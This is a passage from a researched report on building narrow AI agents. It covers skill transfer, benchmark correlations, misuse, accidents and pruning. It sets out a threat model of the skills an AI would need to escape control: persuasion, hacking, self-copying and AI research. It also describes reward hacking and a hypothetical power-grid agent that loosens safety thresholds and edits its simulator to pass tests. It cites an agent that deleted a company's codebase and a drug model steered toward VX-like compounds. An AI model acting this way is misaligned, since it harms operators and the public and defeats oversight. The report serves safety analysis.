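Michaud and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their result, and they tested it by varying the number of layers. The networks above had two hidden layers (layers of calculating units between input and output), so the first could work out the groups and the second could combine them. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combination, down from 27, and they took much longer. These networks still did better than the ones that saw only the combination, so training on the parts must also help in some way that this explanation leaves out.

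The researchers stress that their task is fairly contrived and that it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that narrow training works in many domains. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Parity is an extreme case because partial progress on most real skills does improve performance, as when a driver who judges distances slightly better usually drives slightly better.

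The "broad" training in this experiment also covered only the four skills that the combination needs. This supports teaching a model the prerequisites of its job, but not unrelated subjects such as Roman history. Easier examples of the same skill can help too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) ranks parity examples by how many bits differ from a neutral value, and proves that a network can benefit from starting with the easy ones, in which few bits differ. If only one bit differs, the answer shows whether that bit matters. A builder who knows the parts of a skill can therefore teach them directly. But nobody has a complete list of the parts of programming, and training on everything is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

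### Parts and wholes in language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that during training, language models learn combined tasks after the simple tasks that make them up, in much the same order across model families. This fits the parity result, but the order alone doesn't prove that the simple tasks were necessary, since models might learn them first just because they are easier.

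Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They built an artificial world of 64 entities and eight relations, where each relation links every entity to exactly one entity. A problem gives a starting entity and a chain of relations to follow, much like asking for the neighbour of someone's boss. They trained a small network on every individual step, but included only some of those steps in worked chains. They then tested it on chains containing steps that had appeared only on their own in training.

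A mixture of single steps and worked chains gave better results than either alone. The network needed the single steps for coverage and the chains to learn how to combine them. For longer chains, the best mixture generally contained a larger share of single steps, partly because each long chain uses more of a fixed training budget.

Basic skills also seem to matter for reinforcement learning. In experiments with artificial reasoning problems, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that later training produced real gains in reasoning only if the model had learned the basic operations in its initial training. A builder who starts with very narrow data may therefore be unable to fill the gaps with later training.

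Broad training can help without teaching a model about the world, however. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), models first trained on patterns from grids of cells that change according to local rules. These patterns contain no language or facts. Starting with 164 million fragments of this material helped a model learn ordinary text more than starting with 1.6 billion fragments of natural language. It also improved later scores on school mathematics and on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent that reasons well but knows little. But the models later trained on ordinary text too, so the experiment doesn't show that such patterns can replace it.

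### Whether training on one subject improves another

Many developers include code in a general model's training partly because they expect it to improve reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which it did, even on tasks unrelated to programming. A larger experiment by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, reported in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), complicates this view. They assembled 10 trillion fragments of text and trained models from scratch on the full mixture, the mixture without code, and the mixture without mathematics. They kept the total amount of training the same by training more on the remaining subjects.

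Including code improved programming, as expected, but lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% on average. The effect depended on difficulty, with scores falling 47% on olympiad problems but barely changing on school word problems. Including mathematics raised scores on Codeforces contest problems by 37%, but lowered them by 17% on a test of reasoning about what a given program does.

Removing the code made room for more mathematics in the training data, so this doesn't mean that code damages mathematical ability. But a builder with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off, and the comparison favours a narrower mixture for a mathematics model.

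The experiment also defined code strictly, as programs without comments or explanations. All three mixtures kept text that combines code with explanation, and Zhao and colleagues think such text accounts for much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code. In another experiment, they replaced some of the mathematics with more highly structured worked solutions. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, with almost no loss in programming. The layout of a multi-step argument may therefore carry over between subjects more than anything specific to programs does.

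Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, found something similar within mathematics. They fine-tuned models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. For example, a probability problem solved by double counting (counting the same thing in two ways) shares its topic with other probability problems and its method with some combinatorics problems. Examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five models. A builder who selects training data by subject may therefore leave out the most helpful examples because they belong to another subject.

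#### Transfer in reinforcement learning

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a general model with 4 billion weights. They trained each copy on one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
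| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, though the logic problems probably taught it little mathematics. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its initial training, and that practice on any subject made this ability easier to use. They think logic and puzzles were rarer in the initial data, and the model improved much more at these when it trained on examples of them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) likewise reports that mathematics, code and science gained from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained little.

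Some of these gains may not come from better reasoning. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model scored only around 10% before training. It probably often failed to give an answer that the grading program could read, and training on any subject could fix that. According to *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on code can have the opposite effect, making a model's output so rigid that the grader can't find its answers to other questions.

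The training method also affects how well skills carry over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics problems only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and the other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. On tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, the original model averaged 45.7%, the reinforcement-learning copy 53.2% and the imitation copy 21.1%. On a programming test, the reinforcement-learning copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitation copy fell to 21.9%. But both copies improved on planning problems, from 10.7% to more than 65%.

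Specialised training therefore doesn't reliably make a general model narrower. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made this one better at planning, an ability that a builder worried about loss of control might want to limit. The imitating copy's low scores don't establish a dependable limit either, because a model can score badly on a skill that a little more training would restore.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

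Models that are good at mathematics are usually also good at coding and science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlations. A value of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

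Researchers summarise patterns like this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations. Psychologists have used it on human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a single factor of general intelligence. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied it to 96 models and settings with scores on all 12 benchmarks of a July 2026 leaderboard. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variation among 156 models, though its scores came from the operator of the same leaderboard.

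Benchmark scores can share a common factor even if these models have no single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind for human intelligence in 1916, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies it to AI. For example, one model might have learned 800 out of 1,000 completely separate skills, and another 400. If each benchmark tests 100 of the 1,000 skills chosen at random, the first model will score about 80% on every benchmark and the second about 40%. Scores on different benchmarks will be strongly correlated even though no skill depends on any other, and a developer could teach a model the 100 skills in one benchmark and nothing else.

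Developers sell one model to many kinds of customer, so they tend to improve its performance in every subject at once, which would also make scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability drives all the scores, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately. The benchmark scores look roughly the same in both.

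Progress over time also strengthens the correlation, because newer models are better at almost everything. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. After he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure that it fell at all. The remaining common factor was substantial, but it could reflect either one shared ability or some companies spending more on everything than their rivals.

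The exceptions are more informative, since they show which skills can move separately:

- On a leaderboard of open models, scores in competition mathematics and in reasoning about stories had a correlation of about +0.5 overall. Among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion weights, it was −0.68, according to *BenchScope* (2026). Larger models were better at both, but at a given size, strength in one tended to go with weakness in the other.
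- Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in its data, which it named "Claudiness". Several of Anthropic's Claude models were good at acting as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not automatically make its models exceptional mathematicians.
- Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from the models' other scores. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, and it reversed with a different family of prediction methods.
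- Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models and needed both a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark to describe them.

Krakauer also suggests that the common factor is weakening as developers train models specifically to reason. Its share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024. But that group contained only four models, and Zhu's larger, newer sample still has one dominant factor.

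These correlations cannot show whether a model could have one skill without the others, because almost every model in the samples learned from broad data. The samples include no model that is excellent at programming but lacks other skills.

### Separate skills or a single procedure

Michaud and colleagues describe two ways a general model might work. It might be a large collection of separate skills, each with its own mechanism in the network, or its intelligence might come from a single general procedure that it applies to every subject.

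If the skills are separate, a developer should be able to transfer the ones needed for a job into a smaller model that does the job equally well. Training on one subject should help with another only where the two share some part, and a company should be able to pull ahead in one skill alone by investing in it. Broad training could still be necessary, as in the parity task, but only as a stage in making the narrow model.

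If a model uses a single procedure for all its reasoning, it would use the same one to prove theorems and to plan a business trip. A developer could still leave out facts about travel, but weakening the model's general reasoning would also make it worse at mathematics. Training on any demanding subject should likewise improve reasoning in all of them.

The strict view that a single procedure underlies every skill fits the evidence poorly. The model that Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics got only 30% on the logic test, while the one trained on logic got 98%. AlphaFold is also superhuman at its one task without any general ability. But the view that skills are completely separate doesn't explain why solution methods carry over between topics, or why mathematics practice improved programming in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

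The most plausible view lies in between, with many skills sharing some of their parts. A few parts are specific to one subject, while others, such as breaking a problem into steps or checking an intermediate result, are useful almost everywhere. Programming seems to rely heavily on shared parts. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) found that coding tests draw on a wider range of abilities than any other kind of test it examined, and that narrow fine-tuning therefore puts a model at a disadvantage on them.

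This would mean that some limits reduce an agent's usefulness much more than others. A programming agent should work almost as well without knowledge of Roman history, but losing the ability to carry out a 30-step plan would probably ruin it as a programmer. An agent that keeps this ability could also use it for other purposes. The closer a job comes to open-ended reasoning, the less a builder can expect to limit the agent's general intelligence without also limiting its usefulness.

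Direct evidence is still scarce. Michaud and colleagues also pruned a language model down to writing Python, but they didn't measure what else it could still do. A builder can test which kinds of breadth a particular job needs by copying the design of Zhao and colleagues on a smaller scale. This means training several small models, each without one category of data, and seeing which omissions reduce performance on the job. The builder can then drop the categories that make no difference. The result may not hold for a much larger model, which might learn harder skills with prerequisites of their own, so the test is worth repeating at two or three sizes before training the final model.

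## Which dangers a narrow agent still poses

A builder who knows which skills a job requires can check whether an AI would need any of them to escape human control. If not, the agent could become superhuman at the job and still be unable to escape. This test follows from a suggestion by Bengio and colleagues about how to choose a narrow agent's domain, and it covers only escape. People can still misuse an agent that passes, its builder can specify its goal badly, and it can make mistakes faster than anyone can correct them.

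### The skills an AI would need to escape

An AI has escaped when people can no longer switch it off or correct it. Bengio and colleagues describe several skills that would help it do this:

- **Persuasion.** Until capable robots are common, an AI will depend on people for electricity, hardware and everything else physical. In a company or government with a strict hierarchy, it might only have to persuade the leaders. It would also need to deceive its operators about its goals until they could no longer stop it.
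- **Hacking.** An AI could take over the computer it runs on, or steal cryptocurrency and use the money to influence people.
- **Copying itself.** An AI that runs on many computers across the internet is much harder to switch off than one that runs on a single machine.
- **AI research.** An AI could build a more capable version of itself, with skills that the original lacked.
- **Long planning.** A plan to take control would probably be complex and take a long time to carry out.

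*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar list and adds the ability to evade oversight and to earn or seize money and computing power.

The argument for the test has four steps:

1. To escape, an AI has to get out of people's reach or influence them so that they leave it running.
2. Either route takes some of the skills above.
3. An agent that has learned only a domain without those skills doesn't have them, and getting better at its job won't supply them. A chess program doesn't become a better hacker by playing better chess.
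4. The agent therefore cannot escape by itself, even if it is superhuman at its job.

The second step assumes that the list is complete. Bengio and colleagues consider it futile to try to anticipate how a superintelligence might escape. But completeness is mainly a problem for general systems, since an assessor can list what a narrow one might do.

The third step depends on how the builder made the agent. A general model fine-tuned on chemistry may still be able to persuade people and hack computers, so the builder has to apply the test to everything the agent can do, not just its intended task.

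The conclusion also applies only to an agent acting "by itself", so it excludes both collusion between agents with complementary skills and cases where people release an autonomous agent on purpose.

Some of the skills are more worrying than others because they can make up for skills the agent lacks. An agent that can hack could steal money and pay people to do what it can't. One that can do AI research could build a successor that is good at persuasion. Planning many steps ahead is much less useful without the other skills, as chess programs show. A builder should therefore fail an agent that is capable of any one of hacking, AI research or persuasion, and assume that long planning makes those skills more dangerous.

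Aguirre's scheme puts a superhuman self-driving car in the middle band of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rates the loss-of-control risk from such a car as negligible. The two judgments are compatible if the remaining danger is mostly from crashes.

### A drug-discovery robot and a coding agent

Bengio and colleagues' examples of narrow agents include one that operates a drug-discovery robot. Such an agent might choose a compound, have the robot make it, measure its effect on cells and use the result to choose the next one. A coding agent reads a program, changes it, runs it and fixes any errors. Each works on one subject, but their results on the test are very different.

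| Skill | Drug-discovery robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Not needed | Needed only if it deals with people |
| Hacking | Not needed | Closely related to finding and fixing faults |
| Copying itself | Not needed | Much like installing any other program |
| AI research | Not needed | Largely a matter of writing and running code |
| Long planning | Needed, but only for experiments | Needed for large projects |

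The robot's agent passes if its builder trains it on chemistry and biology and gives it a fixed set of laboratory commands. It could then plan months of experiments but nothing else. A builder could easily make the agent less narrow. If it uses a general language model to read papers and write reports, it gains the model's other skills. If it controls the robot by writing its own programs, it needs to know how to code.

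A coding agent remains dangerous because the knowledge it needs for its job could also help it escape. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and understand what an attacker could do with it. Most AI research experiments consist of changing a training program, running it and examining the results. An agent that can install a web service on a new server has most of the skill it needs to install a copy of itself, although it would also need access to its own weights.

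Evidence from current systems supports this. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited models that did well in basic hacking challenges and had helped find unknown flaws in widely used software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that by August 2026, frontier systems had been involved in crimes such as automated cyberattacks, and developers had classed leading closed models as "High" risk for cyber misuse. It names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a system with frontier-level ability in cyber offence, and recommends monitoring such systems continuously in case they begin to power fully autonomous agents online.

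Researchers have also tested whether agents can replicate themselves, resist shutdown and improve their own scaffolds. The Consensus treats the results as early evidence about separate parts of an escape, and judges that current systems could not yet complete one. Some agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay their running costs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical about sudden leaps in AI's impact, accept in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil) that AI already automates a significant portion of AI research.

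Most of these systems are general models, so the evidence doesn't show exactly what a model trained only on code could do. It might be poor at tricking an employee into revealing a password, for example, but it would still have to understand how programs handle unexpected input, which is central to both testing and attacking software. A builder could try to remove the security knowledge, but the agent would then be more likely to write insecure programs.

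Coding is too broad a domain for the test, so a better option is to choose a smaller domain within it. An agent that only writes spreadsheet formulas, in a language that can't open files or connect to a network, needs far less of the dangerous knowledge than one that maintains a company's servers, though both count as coding.

### Misuse of a narrow model

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that losing control of AI depends on general intelligence, but many other serious risks don't. An expert who wants to develop a biological weapon would get more help from a model with strong biological abilities, even if it were mediocre at everything else, than from one that can also write poetry and book flights.

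In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that one of their drug-design models could also generate known chemical weapons. The model generated new molecules and normally penalized those it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead and steered the model towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including VX and several other known chemical weapons, although the training data had not included those nerve agents.

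The researchers only predicted the molecules' toxicity and made none of them. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to find a way to make the compound, get the ingredients and avoid being poisoned. A drug-discovery robot would do part of this work. So the robot, which easily passes the escape test, may be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a model that only proposes molecules.

Limiting the agent's knowledge further wouldn't help much here. Developers can filter some dangerous biology out of a general model's training data, but a drug-design agent has to predict toxicity to avoid it. The builder instead has to control who uses the agent and what the robot can make. Checking requests one at a time may not be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people can divide some harmful tasks into steps that each look harmless. A narrow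 agent might receive only one of these steps and have no knowledge of what the others are for.

### Badly specified goals and accidents

An agent can also cause harm that nobody intends. Developers usually train agents to maximise a score, and the score may not capture what the developers want. When an agent exploits the difference, it is called reward hacking.

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. The agent needed no knowledge outside the game to find this strategy.

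An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe a video game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in the situations it had seen. Somebody testing a narrow agent should therefore separate features of its environment that have always occurred together.

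These failures were harmless because they happened in games, but much simpler software has seriously disrupted financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to an investigation by two US regulators, the program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

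This rule would normally have prevented the program from selling more than the market could absorb. But many of the buyers were other programs, which quickly resold the contracts to one another. These trades raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. It completed the sale in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. The price of the contracts fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and the Dow Jones index of major American companies was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades across the market that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

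The fall in the futures market stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Regulators later charged a London trader whose deceptive orders had contributed to the crash, so the selling program wasn't the only cause. None of the programs needed general intelligence or any wish to cause harm. Testing the selling program alone would probably not have revealed the danger, which came from its effect on other programs. Similarly, a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe on a road full of other self-driving cars.

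An ordinary mistake can also become serious when a tool is widely used. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The tool could do no harm by itself, but its faults would affect patients in every hospital that relied on it.

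### When pursuing an outcome leads to catastrophe

Most published examples of reward hacking are as harmless as the boat race. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to establish mathematically when reward hacking would be catastrophic. Their work is theoretical, but it gives a reason to limit an agent's capabilities even if the agent can't escape.

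An objective is consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, not how the agent achieves it. "Cure this disease" is consequentialist, while "do what a doctor would do" is not, because it scores the agent's actions. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because the designer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the agent free to use methods the designer would not allow.

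In their model, the designer has true preferences that are too complicated to write down. The agent gets a simplified version, the proxy, and learns how its environment works. It then chooses the plan that scores best on the proxy. To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best the designer can expect from an agent that knows nothing about either the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, leaving the world about as good as before.
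- The primordial value is the best the designer can expect from a highly capable agent with a goal unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something useless to people.

They assume that the primordial value is far below the contemporary value, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two. On this definition, doing nothing and acting at random are both safe, so causing a catastrophe requires competence.

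#### How much information a safe objective needs

The first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*T*, *B*)

Here *T* is the safety threshold, and *B* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It compares a coin that lands heads with probability *T* to one that lands heads with probability *B*. *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

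The factor 1/*p* is there because the first safe outcome described may turn out to be impossible, so the agent needs a list of fallbacks. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the list needs about a million entries.

The theorem requires that the designer fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent be capable enough to find the plan that scores best. The set of possible outcomes must be unrelated to what the designer wants, and learning how good one outcome is must reveal nothing about how good the others are.

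Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the values of *T*, *B* and *p*. With *T* at 0.5, *B* at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel, and a designer could easily provide it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. For the theorem to require that much, safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, half a megabyte might not be enough in the first case, but the theorem doesn't prove that a safe objective is out of reach in practice.

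The condition that outcomes reveal nothing about one another is also unrealistic. Someone who learns that a designer dislikes one blackout can guess that the designer dislikes others. A second theorem allows for this by grouping equally good outcomes, so the agent has to learn about each group only once. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would still be very long, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. An agent that could usually reach at least one outcome in a large safe group would need far fewer alternatives.

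#### A coding agent on a power grid

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a highly capable agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards it for reducing the number of outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would have struggled to get any change accepted.

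The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there may be too many others to list in advance. The agent also causes the disaster by doing its job with the access that job requires, without needing to escape, so narrowing its knowledge would not necessarily prevent the disaster.

Breadth does matter in another way, because the argument depends on the primordial value being far below the contemporary value, and for many narrow agents it isn't. A Go program with a completely arbitrary goal would play strange moves and lose, whereas a power-grid agent with such a goal could leave a country without electricity. A builder can therefore judge how strongly the argument applies by asking what a brilliant agent with the wrong goal could do with the access its job provides.

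#### The right amount of capability

In their third theorem, Marklund and colleagues limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from the best plans available to an agent that knows nothing. A stronger penalty leaves the agent less able to pursue its proxy. They prove that if some of these uninformed plans may turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and penalty strength will produce a better result than the contemporary value, however little information the designer can provide. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too little capability makes an agent useless and too much makes it catastrophic.

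The theorem shows that a suitable level of capability exists, but gives no method for finding it in a real system. Capability here means how far the agent can use knowledge of its environment to raise its score. Developers already impose limits of this kind when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning or stop the training early, though neither limit makes the model narrow. A builder who restricts an agent to one domain but makes it as good as possible within that domain hasn't applied the theorem.

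To reduce the risk without giving up so much capability, Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, so the condition that the proxy stays fixed would no longer hold. They also acknowledge that many deployed systems no longer learn and may not be pursuing a consequentialist objective. Future research would have to establish when such systems are safe.

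### Limiting access instead of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor object that arguments like these confuse capability with power. In AI Snake Oil, they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Proving a theorem takes capability, whereas ordering chemicals or directing an experiment takes power, which an AI has only if people give it. On this view, a builder can use the most capable model available but deny it dangerous access and have people oversee it.

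In a later essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power should lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think that people can control an AI without first giving it the right goals, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard.

Of the 35 developers of agent products studied in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine limited the data or tools their agents could use, and seven had people approve or revise the agents' actions. Five simplified what they expected the agents to do, and one developer described replacing a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. These measures made the agents less flexible or required more human work.

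The flash crash supports this view, because a five-second pause imposed from outside was enough to stop the fall. So does an incident in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent without permission to delete the code could not have made that mistake, however capable it was.

The main reply is that some capabilities produce power. Bengio and colleagues point out that persuasion and hacking give an AI more ways to act, through people and through the computers that control infrastructure. An agent that can only send messages to one employee is severely restricted if it is bad at persuasion, but much less so if it can talk the employee into giving it a password. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues more broadly that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it increasingly takes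 power from its users instead of giving them more.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives to keep AI under adequate oversight, and expect regulation to help where those incentives are not enough. AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened largely without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that the critique mostly doesn't address their argument. The doctors' behavior shows that people adopt useful AI without waiting for permission, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice hasn't given it control of anything.

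Capability is different from power, but a builder can't always limit one without considering the other. Access limits should work well for the drug-discovery robot, whose agent has no skills for getting around them. They are less reliable for a coding agent, because software enforces most of them and the agent's job is to understand and change software.

In the power grid example, the operator could keep the simulator and the safety thresholds on a separate system that the agent can't change, and have an engineer approve every update. These restrictions would prevent both tricks. If the agent is also an excellent hacker, the operator should enforce the most important thresholds with physical equipment that no program can adjust.

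## Building a narrow agent by training, distilling or pruning

After choosing a domain, the builder needs a model that is competent in that domain and, ideally, in no other. The builder can train a new network or adapt a general model. Training a new network gives better assurance about what the agent can't do, but adapting a general model costs much less and usually produces a better specialist.

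| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on domain data | The model never sees other subjects | Domain data may be scarce, or lack the simpler skills the job depends on |
| Distil a general model into a new one | The teacher's probabilities are more informative than plain answers | The student can pick up the teacher's faults |
| Train a new model on synthetic data from a general model | The builder can generate as much data as the job needs and inspect it | Errors that the builder overlooks end up in the new model |
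| Prune a general model | Much of the original training survives | Unwanted abilities may survive too |
| Fine-tune a general model | Cheapest and quickest | The general abilities remain |

Training from scratch can fail, as it did for the parity networks that never learned a combined task from combined examples alone. Distillation and synthetic data make up for a shortage of data by using a general model as a teacher. Given a picture of a handwritten 4, for example, the teacher might assign a probability of 90% to 4 and 8% to 9. In distillation, the student learns to match these probabilities, which also teach it that the two digits look alike, whereas with synthetic data it is given only the label "4".

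Starting the student from random weights also has a safety advantage. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained such a student to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted abilities, whereas a few steps of fine-tuning can usually restore those abilities in the model it imitated.

### Why fine-tuning doesn't make a model narrow

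Michaud and colleagues point out that most specialist models today are general models that a developer has fine-tuned. These models tend to keep their general abilities because the training loss measures only their answers on the chosen subject and doesn't reward them for losing other abilities. If a model gets worse at another subject, such as chemistry, that is a side effect.

The side effects can be small. *PragReST* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to understand implied meaning. The model's score fell from 71.6% to 70.7% on a general knowledge test and from 97.4% to 97.0% on competition mathematics problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned each of eight models on 13 narrow datasets. For six of the models, the average score on tests of science, school mathematics and following instructions changed by at most 1.7 percentage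 points.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The original weights remain intact, so anyone who can remove the adapter recovers the full general model.

A developer can also tell a model to refuse questions outside its job, but *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that this leaves the unneeded knowledge in the weights. It proposes an adjustable network that makes only part of its ability available for each request. Because this restriction can be reversed, it protects against users but not against whoever controls the setting.

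### How pruning works

The parts that a developer prunes are often neurons, small calculating units that each have their own incoming and outgoing weights. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the model's average loss on examples from the domain.
2. Switch off one part by setting its weights to zero, and measure the loss again. The size of the change is that part's score. Repeat this for every part.
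3. Delete the parts with the lowest scores until the network is small enough.
4. Retrain the remaining network on domain examples to repair the damage.

In symbols, the score of a part *g* is

*s*(*g*) = | average of [*L*(*θ*) − *L*(*θ* without *g*)] |

where *θ* stands for all the weights, *L* is the loss, and the average runs over the domain examples. If the loss on Python code rises from 1.30 to 1.34 without a certain neuron, that neuron scores 0.04. Other subjects don't enter into the score, so a neuron that matters for both Python and persuasion will stay.

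Switching off every part of a language model in turn takes too long. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate the score from derivatives like those used in training:

*ŝ*(*g*) = | Σ *θᵢ* · ∂*L*/∂*θᵢ* |, summed over the weights *i* in *g*

The derivative gives the effect of a small change in a weight, and multiplying it by the weight's value gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing the weight.

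They also tried preparing a network for pruning with extra training on the domain. This training minimises *L* + *λR*, where *λ* sets the strength of a group-sparsity penalty:

*R*(*θ*) = Σ over parts *g* of √(Σ *θᵢ*² over the weights *i* in *g*)

A neuron with two weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. The penalty pushes a neuron's weights toward zero just as strongly when they are small, so the weights of neurons that contribute little to the domain shrink to zero. Useful neurons keep their weights because shrinking them would raise the loss.

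Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They tried to keep one skill and remove the other. After ordinary pruning, a little further training could often restore part of the unwanted skill, though this varied a lot between networks. After training with the penalty, they could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill no matter how many neurons they deleted.

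### Pruning compared with distillation and training from scratch

Michaud and colleagues then compared training from scratch, distillation and pruning on handwritten digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning reached this target with fewer training examples than the other two methods. Only pruning could consistently produce accurate networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

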